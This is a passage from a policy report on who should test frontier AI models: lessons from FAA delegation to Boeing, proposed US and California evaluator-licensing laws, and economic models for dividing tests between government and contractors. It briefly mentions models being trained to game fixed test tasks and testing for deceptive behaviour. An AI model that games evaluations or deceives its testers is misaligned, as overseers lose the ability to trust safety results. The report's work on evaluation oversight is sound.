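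The inquiries did not all blame delegation itself. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective and had contributed to aviation's strong safety record. The international panel thought extensive delegation could be safe if the FAA stayed properly involved. That seems fair, since the FAA had delegated work for decades without a comparable disaster. The danger came from delegating the assessment of a new and poorly understood system to people whose employer was in a hurry.

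Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each new member of a manufacturer's unit and assign its own advisers to the unit's members. Managers who interfere with the unit's work face penalties. Except for routine tasks, the FAA can't delegate a finding on a critical design feature until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit technical staff.

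Employees still face this pressure. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the law found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against unit members but hadn't removed them. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations. It said that in one of them, an employee had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX that didn't meet the standards, so that the company could deliver it on time.

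The FAA still delegates work to Boeing, and renewed the company's authority for three years from June 2025. In late September 2025, the agency began letting Boeing issue final airworthiness certificates again for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. The FAA had taken over that job for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. It said that sharing the job would give its inspectors more time to watch how Boeing builds the planes.

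AI developers' own safety tests resemble the work of Boeing's unit, except that in Britain and the US no agency has to approve the result. METR's staff inside Anthropic are better protected than Boeing's unit members because Anthropic doesn't employ them. But a government that relied on the METR staff's work would, like the FAA, have trouble knowing which parts of the company needed a closer look.

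### How many of the conditions does AI testing meet?

Outside testing worked best in these industries when the agency had a stable written protocol, measurements that others could repeat, unannounced checks, meaningful penalties, and enough skilled staff of its own. AI testing partly meets some of these conditions, and Britain comes closest to having enough skilled government staff.

AISI's staff run difficult tests themselves, so they can write a protocol and recognise a bad result. CAISI and the European AI Office have smaller technical teams. The FAA's trouble with Boeing, like NASA's with the space shuttle, suggests that all three would lose the ability to judge tests if they stopped running them.

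An AI test is easier to repeat than a car crash test in one respect, because a computer can run the same model hundreds of times. But results vary from one attempt to the next. If a model's true success rate is 30%, an evaluator needs about 80 attempts to estimate it to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence. AISI gave Mythos Preview only ten attempts at its simulated corporate network. Evaluators can now repeat short, automated tests enough times, but mostly can't do the same for long attacks or studies with human volunteers.

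AI evaluators also lack an agreed way to calibrate their equipment. NHTSA's contractors must be able to trace the accuracy of their instruments to standards kept by NIST, CAISI's parent agency. A government could have every AI contractor first test the same older model, whose weights are public and don't change. A contractor that couldn't reproduce the known score would have to fix its setup before testing anything new. This would catch broken tools and weak prompting, though a team could do well on the old model and still struggle to bring out a new model's full abilities.

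AI testing is further from having a written protocol. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. The EU's contractors have to write a standard procedure, but it can't be a fixed set of tasks, because a developer could train a model to give the right answers on those tasks without making it any safer elsewhere. Designing a car for its crash test does less harm, because a fuel tank designed to pass the leak test will at least leak less in that kind of crash.

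Governments could standardise the test method but keep the tasks private and have testers replace them regularly. The protocol would fix the number of attempts, the token budgets, the state of the safeguards, the rules for spotting cheating and the records to keep. Contractors would have clear instructions, and there would be no published test for models, or the companies that train them, to recognise.

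A government can check released models unannounced by opening ordinary accounts with a developer, much as NHTSA buys cars from dealers, and testing the version that the public gets. That would show whether the safeguards that testers saw before release are in place, which AISI couldn't confirm for GPT-5.5. The government would have to repeat the check from time to time, because a developer can change a model on its own servers without telling anyone. Unannounced checks are nearly impossible before release, because the government has to get the model from the developer, which then knows which version it has handed over and when.

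Britain and the US are weakest on penalties. Car, drug and aviation regulators can force a recall, reject a study or ground an aircraft, but neither AISI nor CAISI has a comparable power over a developer whose model fails a test. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine a provider of general-purpose AI up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access for an evaluation. It will take a few contested cases to show whether developers fear these fines as much as Volkswagen feared losing approval for its 2016 diesels.

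## What would government do if private evaluators were licensed?

Under licensing, the government approves and checks private evaluators instead of testing AI models itself. Developers hire an evaluator from the approved list and usually pay it. American financial auditing works similarly. Listed companies choose and pay their auditors, but the auditors must be registered with a public oversight board.

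### How a licence would work

The most detailed plan is in the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write the licensing rules.

An evaluator applying for a licence would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep up with new models. The under secretary could approve the application only after finding that the evaluator was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. The office would therefore need someone who could tell whether a proposed hacking test would bring out a model's full ability.

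Only "very large" developers, meaning those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed evaluator. Each would choose its own evaluator and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The evaluator's report would have to describe any important limits on that access. Developers in the tier below would need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety plan. That auditor wouldn't need a licence, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out in a favourable analysis.

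The FRONTIER Act would let developers pay this yearly auditor, but the fee couldn't depend on the result, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The bill leaves licensed evaluators' conflicts of interest to the under secretary's regulations instead of repeating those rules for them.

Licensed evaluators would measure what a model can do and also judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. AISI and CAISI don't normally make that judgement, which requires more than test scores.

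The evaluator would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the report first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the evaluator would then have seven days to say whether that response was adequate. The developer would have to publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The under secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" the findings. If an evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

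An evaluator would lose its licence if it seriously departed from its plan, stopped being independent, or used methods that new technology had made obsolete. It would also lose the licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had recommended a fix that the developer didn't make. That exception improves on an earlier draft, under which the evaluator would have lost its licence even if it had given a clear warning.

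The threat of losing the licence matters because evaluators would face little risk of liability in court. A victim of an AI catastrophe could sue the evaluator only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. If the under secretary missed careless work, probably nobody else would punish it.

### What is law and what is only proposed

Obernolte and Trahan released the earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), in June. It would make CAISI responsible for licensing evaluators, authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, and let CAISI charge fees to evaluators and large developers. CAISI would leave NIST but stay in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer. The licensing scheme would expire after three years, and developers wouldn't need an evaluator until the end of the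 first year, so it would produce only about two years of audits.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labour groups, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) notes that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The draft's sponsors have since put parts of it into separate bills. The FRONTIER Act contains the licensing scheme, and the AI Security and Innovation Act would make CAISI permanent.

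The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Like the other bills, it will expire in early January if it hasn't passed. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no money for the new under secretary's office. The bill charges large developers a registration fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

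California has gone furthest towards a licensing system. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September (Mondaq, 2026). From 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law to register with the state's Government Operations Agency. Auditors can't review their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company in the past 12 months. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier for evaluators that can demonstrate expertise in AI risks.

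Neither California law requires a developer to buy an audit. SB 813 does offer an incentive, because a developer sued over harm from its model can cite the audit in court. Under the law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," such a case. This could encourage good audits, but a company that mainly wants legal protection may look for a lenient auditor.

Nine days later Newsom ordered the agency to move faster. It must publish the criteria for the higher tier by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the deadline for opening the register. Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing approved evaluators inside AI companies and having them check the companies' safety plans and risk assessments.

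Illinois's SB 315 is a state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The Great American AI Act draft would turn it, along with laws in California and New York, into national rules on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The FRONTIER Act could displace SB 315 by barring states from imposing new duties on developers for audits and catastrophic risk, and Trahan's office names SB 315 as one of the ban's targets. It's less clear whether the ban would reach California's new laws, since they mainly regulate auditors.

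The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary and involves no licence. President Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and the companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors. Scott Kupor has suggested that government officials could verify compliance, but it's still unclear who would do this.

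| Text | Status in December 2026 | Who selects and pays the evaluator | What the public body must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Large developer, from licensed firms | License evaluators, review their reports and test models |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Very large developer, from licensed firms | License evaluators, order repeat assessments and justify emergency orders |
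| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; registration compulsory from 2029 | Company, if it wants an audit | Judge evaluators' expertise and investigate violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | State law | For any required audit, probably the developer | Recognise an inadequate audit |
| White House Accord | Signed but voluntary | Company | Verify compliance, if officials adopt Kupor's idea |

### Would licensing save public staff?

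Licensing moves the cost of routine testing to developers, but the government still needs people who can test models. The FRONTIER Act would require the under secretary to revoke a licence when an evaluator's methods become obsolete. AISI's practice networks became too easy within months, and AISI noticed because it ran the tests itself. An office that only read reports might keep approving a hacking test long after every leading model could pass it.

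Suppose five developers qualify and each receives two reports a year. Each report covers three risks: hacking, mass-casualty weapons and loss of control. The licensing office would receive 30 sets of findings a year. To keep evaluators careful, it would repeat the tests for one in five, or six a year.

If each test takes four people three weeks, as in the earlier cost example, the six tests would take only 72 person-weeks, less than two people work in a year. The office would still need 12 testers, because hacking specialists can't fill in for biologists. They would spend most of their time judging applications, updating tests and settling disputes. At IFP's rate, they would cost $4.2 million a year. Secure computing and new tests would add $3 million, and tokens and expert graders $300,000, for a total of $7.5 million. Three public teams that tested 24 models a year for the same risks would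 cost about $17.1 million. On these assumptions, licensing would save the government a little more than half.

The $7.5 million excludes the cost of lawyers, investigators and administrators, which could use up much of the saving. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the Government Operations Agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year. That version covered only enrolling auditors and taking complaints about them. A federal office would probably spend less, since it would license far fewer firms. Still, the upper estimate equals CAISI's whole appropriation for fiscal 2026.

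Financial auditing also suggests that a licensing body needs a large staff. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after auditors failed to stop accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. The board employs hundreds of people and inspects the largest audit firms every year. It has far more audits to check than an AI licensing office would, but accounting standards change much more slowly than AI tests.

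The FRONTIER Act would also make it hard for government scientists to repeat a test. Its section on licensed evaluators gives the government the evaluators' full reports and supporting materials, but not the model itself. The under secretary could order another assessment from a licensed evaluator, but the government would need the developer's permission to have its own employees repeat the test, unless another law required access.

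Disputes would be the hardest cases. If an evaluator called a developer's safeguards inadequate and the developer said the test was badly designed, the under secretary would need someone who could read the transcripts and rerun the doubtful parts of the test. The bill lets the under secretary set up expert panels to advise on licences. These would help, but many of the best outside experts have worked for a developer or might want to work for an evaluator.

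### Speed, competition and the developer's choice

Supporters argue that private evaluators can move faster than officials. Trahan's office calls them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Private evaluators can pay higher salaries than CAISI and don't need Congress to approve their budgets. If several firms grew to meet the demand, they could employ many more testers than a government would.

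Licensing would also improve on voluntary access just before a release. A licensed evaluator would have access throughout the year, whereas AISI had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The FRONTIER Act also covers models that developers use only internally. If new evidence undermined an evaluator's earlier conclusion, the evaluator would have seven days to report the change.

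The system would start slowly, however. Very large developers wouldn't need to hire an evaluator until a year after the under secretary licensed the first firm able to take on a client. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. If the first licence followed six months later, developers would have until about the end of February 2029 to hire an evaluator. If no firm qualified, the requirement would never take effect.

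That could happen, because the licensing standard is very demanding. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. An under secretary who had to find every part of a plan adequate might license nobody, or lower the standard so that the system could start.

Fathom, the group behind California's SB 813, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to create a competitive market of evaluators. Competition should encourage evaluators to hire good testers and develop better methods. But the developer is the customer, and it may prefer a quick, cheap evaluator that asks few difficult questions. The bill's section on licensed evaluators would not stop a developer from switching evaluators after a harsh report, though the under secretary could write a rule against it.

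Under Gujarat's old pollution audit system, the regulator could strike off dishonest audit firms, but false reports were still common while factories chose their auditors and nobody repeated the readings. AI evaluators would have better access than those auditors and probably better pay. The FRONTIER Act also allows repeat assessments, so its system could work better if the under secretary ordered them often. Letting the government assign evaluators, or at least approve any change of evaluator, would address the problem more directly.

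The requirement to be independent of the AI industry may also be hard to meet. An evaluator that earns all its fees from five AI companies depends on that industry, even if it owns no shares in any of them. Donors like METR's might not want to fund compulsory audits of some of the world's richest companies. A levy on developers, paid into a common pool, would let the government pay evaluators without using tax money, but neither federal text proposes one for this purpose.

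The market could also be too small for the government to enforce its rules. If only two firms held licences, revoking one would leave every developer dependent on the other. The FRONTIER Act requires the Government Accountability Office to report each year on the number of licensed evaluators, their capacity and their independence. Those reports could reveal a shortage but wouldn't provide a replacement for a firm that lost its licence.

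Even a good evaluator might not change what a developer does. Transformer points out that the Great American AI Act draft doesn't require companies to follow their auditors' recommendations. The FRONTIER Act requires companies to respond. Under both texts, regulations would determine when corrective action is mandatory.

### What would government testing be for?

The federal proposals differ on what CAISI would do once private firms were auditing developers. The Great American AI Act draft would have CAISI license evaluators and keep testing American and foreign models. CAISI staff reviewing an audit report could then ask colleagues who test models whether its methods made sense. But developers might share less with CAISI if they saw it as a regulator, and CAISI would be overseeing companies whose interests it now promotes abroad.

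Like the AI Security and Innovation Act, the draft also bars governments from using information that a company gives CAISI to regulate the activity it concerns. That could prevent officials from acting on CAISI's own tests. Suppose a licensed evaluator approved a model's safeguards, and CAISI then broke through them while testing a version that the developer had supplied voluntarily. The developer could argue that officials weren't allowed to act on the result. The draft also requires CAISI to refer problems it finds in audits for enforcement, so Congress would need to clarify how the two provisions fit together.

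The FRONTIER Act makes the new under secretary responsible for licensing, and its official summary doesn't mention CAISI. If Congress passed this bill and the AI Security and Innovation Act as written, the Commerce Department could end up with one office with legal authority over evaluators and another with the testers. The two could work well together, but if they disagreed, the under secretary could be left relying on the licensed firms' own account of their work.

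Trahan and Obernolte's draft keeps CAISI testing models, so it doesn't propose replacing government testing with outside evaluators, which Representative Gottheimer argues can't be done. The proposals differ on whose result should count before a release. Gottheimer's bill would generally make a developer wait for the NSA and follow its recommendations, while the FRONTIER Act would normally let a developer release a model between its evaluator's six-monthly reports.

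Public testing would also answer different questions. A report on whether a company manages its risks adequately won't necessarily show a hospital or bank which attacks a new model has made easier. And developers release models so often that one audit report might cover several.

The commerce secretary would need independent technical advice most in an emergency. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order suspending a model would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. If the only evidence came from an evaluator the developer had hired, the developer could challenge that evaluator's methods. The secretary would then need government testers who had checked the danger themselves.

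## How can a government decide which tests to run itself?

Even with licensed evaluators, a government would need some testers of its own and have to decide which tests they should run. Economists have studied the same choice for prisons, rubbish collection and diplomacy. Two of their theories explain when a contractor is likely to do worse than a public employee, though the theories sometimes imply different choices for AI tests.

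### Work that depends on loyalty

Governments everywhere use public agencies that most people consider inefficient. In *Public and Private Bureaucracies*, the economist Williamson (1999) argued that such agencies suit some kinds of work and not others, depending on three features of the job.

Any organisation, public or private, has good reason to do a job itself when the job needs specialised investment and is hard to specify. Specialised investment means skills or equipment that are worth much more to one customer than to anyone else. If a firm builds a practice network that only one agency wants, either side can exploit the other when they renegotiate the price. A job that is hard to specify leads to a vague contract, which leaves more to renegotiate.

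The third feature, which Williamson called probity, is the loyalty and honesty that the state needs from the people doing the work. His main example is foreign affairs, where a president needs diplomats who report bad news accurately and carry out policies they dislike. Secure jobs, modest financial rewards and many rules give a diplomat less reason to distort a report for money, though they look wasteful. Williamson still regarded a public agency as a last resort, for work that markets, contracts and regulated companies would do worse.

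AI tests have these features to different degrees. A secure building full of classified threat information is a specialised investment, but testers' general skills aren't, because good testers can work for many employers. Most tests of a new model are hard to specify. Loyalty matters most for testers who know what an intelligence agency has learned about a hostile group. The theory therefore strongly supports governments testing models for nuclear risks themselves, but only weakly supports them running routine checks of safeguards.

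In *A Critical Assessment of Transaction Cost Theory and Governance of Public Services*, Dagdeviren and Robertson argue that Williamson built his account mainly on core state functions, so it fits other public services poorly. They also think his account could justify almost any arrangement. That worry is fair here because an official who wants to keep a test in-house can always call it hard to specify.

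Loyalty can also conflict with independence. *Governance as integrity* (2019) examines both independence and probity in internal oversight at the United Nations. CAISI's staff were loyal to the administration when they obeyed the instruction to stop publishing in June 2026, and the public learned less as a result. Running a test inside government protects its secrets, but it doesn't ensure that anyone hears about an unwelcome result.

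### A contractor's two incentives

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, built a mathematical model of the choice. A government wants a service and can specify the basic version in a contract, but not every situation that might arise. Whoever manages the service can put effort into two things:

- Improving quality. Effort *i* raises the value of the service by β(*i*), after subtracting any extra running costs.
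- Cutting costs. Effort *e* saves *c*(*e*) but lowers quality by *b*(*e*).

The contract can't describe either change in advance, so what matters is who decides when the contract doesn't say. If a contractor controls the facility, it can cut costs without permission and keep the whole saving. To get paid for better quality, it has to renegotiate with the government, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. The contractor therefore maximises

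½β(*i*) + *c*(*e*) − *e* − *i*

The harm to quality, *b*(*e*), doesn't appear in this formula, so the contractor cuts costs too much. The contractor also puts too little effort into improving quality, because it gets only half the benefit.

A government employee needs permission for both kinds of change. The government could also replace the employee and still use part of the idea, so the two sides bargain over only a fraction of the gain, λ. This is 1 if the employee is irreplaceable and lower if someone else could carry out much of the idea. The employee gets half of that fraction and maximises

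(λ/2)[β(*i*) + *c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*)] − *e* − *i*

The government now considers the harm before approving a saving. But the employee's reward is smaller, so the employee puts less effort into cutting costs and, unless λ is 1, into improving quality.

In the model, contracting is always cheaper, but quality may be higher or lower. In-house provision is better when the harm from cost-cutting is nearly as large as the savings, and either quality improvements don't matter much or public employees have almost as much reason as contractors to make them.

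Suppose a tester could put $15,000 of effort into developing a better way to bring out a model's abilities, and the improvement would be worth $40,000. If λ is one half, an employee would receive a quarter of that value. The tester could also take a shortcut that saves $20,000 but costs the public $35,000 in missed findings.

| | Contractor | Government employee |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation: costs $15,000, worth $40,000 | Receives $20,000, so makes it; net gain $25,000 | Would receive $10,000, so doesn't; no gain |
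| Shortcut: saves $20,000, costs the public $35,000 | Takes it; net loss $15,000 | Government refuses permission; no loss |
| Total | Gain of $10,000 | $0 |
| Total if the shortcut costs the public $60,000 | Loss of $15,000 | $0 |

Contracting is better in the first case and in-house testing in the second. The two are equal when the shortcut costs the public $45,000.

The result also depends on how well the government rewards its own staff. If the employee received more than 37.5% of the innovation's value, the innovation would be worth the effort, and in-house testing would gain $25,000. In-house testing would then be better than contracting, even with the less harmful shortcut. A scientist may also develop a better method for the chance to publish it, which AISI can offer more easily than CAISI.

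The example differs from the original model in two ways. Hart and colleagues assume that the harm from a shortcut never exceeds the savings, and that both sides can see the shortcut. The loss in the first case arises because the shortcut is hidden. If the government could see the shortcut, it could pay the contractor, say, $25,000 to abandon it, and both would be better off.

A contractor can take many hidden shortcuts when testing an AI model. It might try one set of tools instead of five, or assign its least experienced people. The model would then score lower, which would make it look safer in the report.

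The evidence from prisons is suggestive but thin, as Hart and colleagues admit. Private American prisons were perhaps 10% cheaper, mainly because they paid guards less. Over 15 months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons, though differences in reporting may explain some of the gap. The contract for a New Jersey detention centre specified the types of workers the company had to hire, but the company could meet those terms by hiring guards whose experience was in guarding warehouses. When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a payphone.

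A contract for AI testing that required "qualified staff" would have the same weakness unless it named them.

Hart and colleagues also apply the model to other services. They favour private companies for making weapons, because governments can specify how a weapon must perform and innovation is very valuable. They favour public employees for foreign policy, because a government often changes its mind and would have to pay a contractor more each time. A hacking test is like making weapons in that innovation matters a lot, but it is also like foreign policy, because an unexpected release may require testers to drop their planned work that day.

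The basic model assumes that the government acts in the public interest. Hart and colleagues then consider politicians who take bribes and politicians who reward supporters with public jobs. They find that the first kind contract out too much and the second too little. They don't consider politicians who want to suppress a finding, so the model can't be used to judge how much political independence testers need.

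### Matching developers to tests

A paper on AI testing itself, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, asks a narrower question: who should design and build each test. It compares four approaches:

- A state institute builds the test. This protects secrets and avoids dependence on AI companies, but it's expensive and doesn't help outside evaluators grow.
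- The institute builds it with experts it hires. This brings in specialist knowledge without giving up oversight, at the cost of more coordination.
- An outside evaluator builds it with a grant. This leaves room for experiments, but officials have less control over quality.
- The AI company builds it. The company has the skills and the model, but also a conflict of interest.

The paper's main text lists eight criteria for choosing between these options, though its abstract mentions nine. Four concern the risk: how rare the necessary subject knowledge is, how sensitive the information is, how urgently the government needs the test, and whether the test's builder has good reason to want the risk prevented. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, how much technical skill it takes, and how easily officials can verify that the finished test works.

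The government first works out who has the skills, information, access and money to build the test. From those candidates, it then looks for the quickest and most efficient one that is independent enough given how serious the risk is. If a capable candidate has a conflict of interest, the government should ask whether it could tell if the candidate's test didn't work, and how long that would take. This is probably the most useful question in the paper, and it concerns the same problem as the hidden shortcut.

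The criteria can conflict. Thurnherr and colleagues say that if serious harm could come soon and no good test exists, whoever can build one fastest should do it. Often that will be the AI company, which already has the model and people who know it. Choosing by urgency could therefore give the most important tests to the organisation with the worst conflict of interest. Secrecy and skill can conflict too, because few people have both a security clearance and recent experience of testing leading models.

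The paper assigns no weights to the criteria, and its authors say it isn't detailed enough to work as an algorithm. It also leaves open how large each risk is. It mostly treats independence as independence from AI companies, so it offers little help with pressure from ministers, though it warns that budget cuts could make a state institute a single point of failure. Its authors include staff from AISI, Apollo and SecureBio, which all build such tests, so they have practical experience but also an interest in who gets the work.

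In *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) draw on nine evaluation regimes in other industries. They recommend that public bodies take a direct role in safety-critical tests, especially those that look inside a model. Private evaluators could run tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs, under public oversight. This is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't fully fit hacking tests, which may need only inputs and outputs yet still depend heavily on the tester's skill.

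### Five tests

These ideas lead to different arrangements for different tests.

| Test | Suggested arrangement | Main reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons knowledge | Cleared state staff, or a government weapons laboratory, run it; outsiders write the textbook questions | Even marking an answer can reveal a secret | The model fails the textbook questions, so the secret part adds little |
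| Ability to carry out cyber attacks | A state team tests the strongest models; contractors build practice networks and take the overflow | A weak test looks like a safe model, and officials need the answer quickly | Contractors repeatedly find as much as the state team on the same models |
| Help for novices in biology | A university or nonprofit runs occasional studies under contract | Most of the information is unclassified, and a permanent team would often be idle | The study has to focus on a step that intelligence agencies are secretly worried about |
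| Deceptive behaviour | Grants for research, plus outside evaluators with deep access to developers; a few state scientists work alongside them | Nobody can yet specify a good test, and developers hold most of the evidence | A law gives state testers the same access, or researchers agree on a reliable method |
| Routine safeguard check | Contractors run it on released models, and the state repeats a sample | The task is frequent, easy to describe and cheap to repeat | Repeats keep finding failures that the contractor missed |

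The nuclear case is the easiest to decide, because secrecy, loyalty and the harm from a careless mistake are all reasons for the government to run the tests itself. American weapons laboratories count as part of the government here, although companies run them.

For cyber attacks, Thurnherr and colleagues recommend funding several outside evaluators and perhaps requiring AI companies to build tests as well, because expertise exists outside government and most of the information isn't classified. Both reasons still hold, but the paper dates from January 2025, when no model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks. Since then the tests have become longer and more dangerous, and their results depend more on the tester's effort. A country that tests enough models to keep a permanent team busy should run the most important tests itself, while one that tests only a few models a year would probably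 do better to pay outside evaluators.

The sources disagree about how hard it is to study whether a model helps novices in biology. Thurnherr and colleagues expect such a study to be fairly cheap to develop because it doesn't involve a long technical process. The AI Security Institute calls studies with human participants time-consuming and says they require very careful design. Its view deserves more weight because the Institute has run such studies.

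These human studies can make cheaper automated tests more useful by showing what level of ability in a model should cause concern. The automated tests can then track whether new models reach that level. A university could repeat the human study every year or so, while the state institute ran the automated tests on each important release. The contract could set the number of participants, how they would be paid, and the method of analysis before anyone saw the results. Because the government can specify most of what makes such a study good in advance, the university is less likely to take a hidden shortcut.

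The two economic theories conflict most over who should test for deceptive behaviour. The work is hard to specify, which is one of Williamson's reasons for keeping work inside government. But it also needs a lot of innovation, which favours outside evaluators in the model by Hart and colleagues. Grants avoid part of the conflict, because the government doesn't need to specify a result. But they don't give researchers access to a developer's internal records. The government also needs a few of its own scientists in the field to judge what the grants produce.

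In a routine safeguard check, an evaluator might send a released model a large, changing set of harmful requests and count how many it answers. The government can see what it bought and repeat part of the check within days. Finding new ways past the safeguards takes inventive experts, and the government should pay for that work separately. Otherwise a contractor could keep testing only last year's attacks and reporting that the model resists them.

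### Dividing one test between two teams

In most of these arrangements, the government and outside evaluators share the work, and there are two main ways to divide it. The government can run tests that outsiders write, as AISI has often done, or it can set the test, have contractors run it, and recheck some of the results.

The best way to divide the testing depends on where poor work is easiest to hide. Officials can read a finished set of questions, ask other experts to review it and try it on an older model. They will find it much harder to tell whether a contractor got a new model to perform at its best. This favours AISI's approach for the tests where missing an ability would do the most damage.

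Having the state set tests and recheck contractors' results suits routine work better, because a small team can oversee several contractors. Rechecking has to make shortcuts unprofitable. Suppose a shortcut saves a contractor $20,000 and the state repeats one test in five. If a repeat always exposed the shortcut, the contractor would need to lose more than $100,000 when caught (20,000 ÷ 0.2). Withholding a $300,000 fee would easily be enough. But if repeat tests caught only one shortcut in four, the penalty would have to exceed $400,000. Losing the fee would then not be enough to deter the contractor, though the threat of also losing future contracts might be.

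A small government team can therefore supervise contractors only if its testers are very good. They need to be able to run any test they recheck, though they don't need to run every test.

The penalty should also depend on how the contractor worked, because even a careful evaluator can miss something by chance. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, an honest team that makes ten attempts has about a 35% chance of seeing no successes (0.9¹⁰). The government should punish a contractor for skipping a required setup or hiding failed runs, but not just because the government later gets a higher score.

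To enforce that rule, the state needs records, because officials' ability to scrutinise an outsider's results depends partly on how well the outsider documented the test (*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, 2025). Common instructions also help, and in July 2026 the international network of state testing institutes (NAAIMES, 2026) published guidance for outside evaluators on choosing tests, writing a protocol and bringing out a model's abilities.

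A government can also give contractors practice tasks early and withhold the scored tasks until the test begins. Testers who tune their tools on the same tasks they use for scoring may overestimate a model, so AISI uses separate tasks for each. Withholding the scored tasks would prevent contractors from tailoring their tools to those tasks, but they could still make a weak effort during the test.

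Mixed designs have their own risks. If the state writes every task, all its contractors will share its blind spots, so each contractor should choose some tasks itself. Contractors could also run quick automated tests on every model and pass worrying results to the state for deeper study. But AISI considers it an open question when a quick test can replace a deep one. If a quick test misses a dangerous ability, the contractor won't refer the model to the state, which might have found it. The state should therefore study a few models in depth regardless of their quick-test results.

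A state institute can also help contractors get access to AI models. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that it negotiate with AI companies on the contractors' behalf, and perhaps temporarily accept some of the contractors' legal liability. A developer that wanted good relations with the institute would then find it more awkward to exclude a contractor for being critical. The contractor would depend less on the developer but more on the government.

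A government with no skilled testers shouldn't begin with a mixed design, because it would have nobody to set the tests or check the results. It could hire a few people and have them start with models whose weights are public. For smaller countries, Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with leading AI companies could test models on their behalf, which would avoid a lot of duplicated work. But a decision in Washington cut off Britain's access to new models for 17 days in 2026, and a country with no testers of its own would have even fewer alternatives if it lost access.
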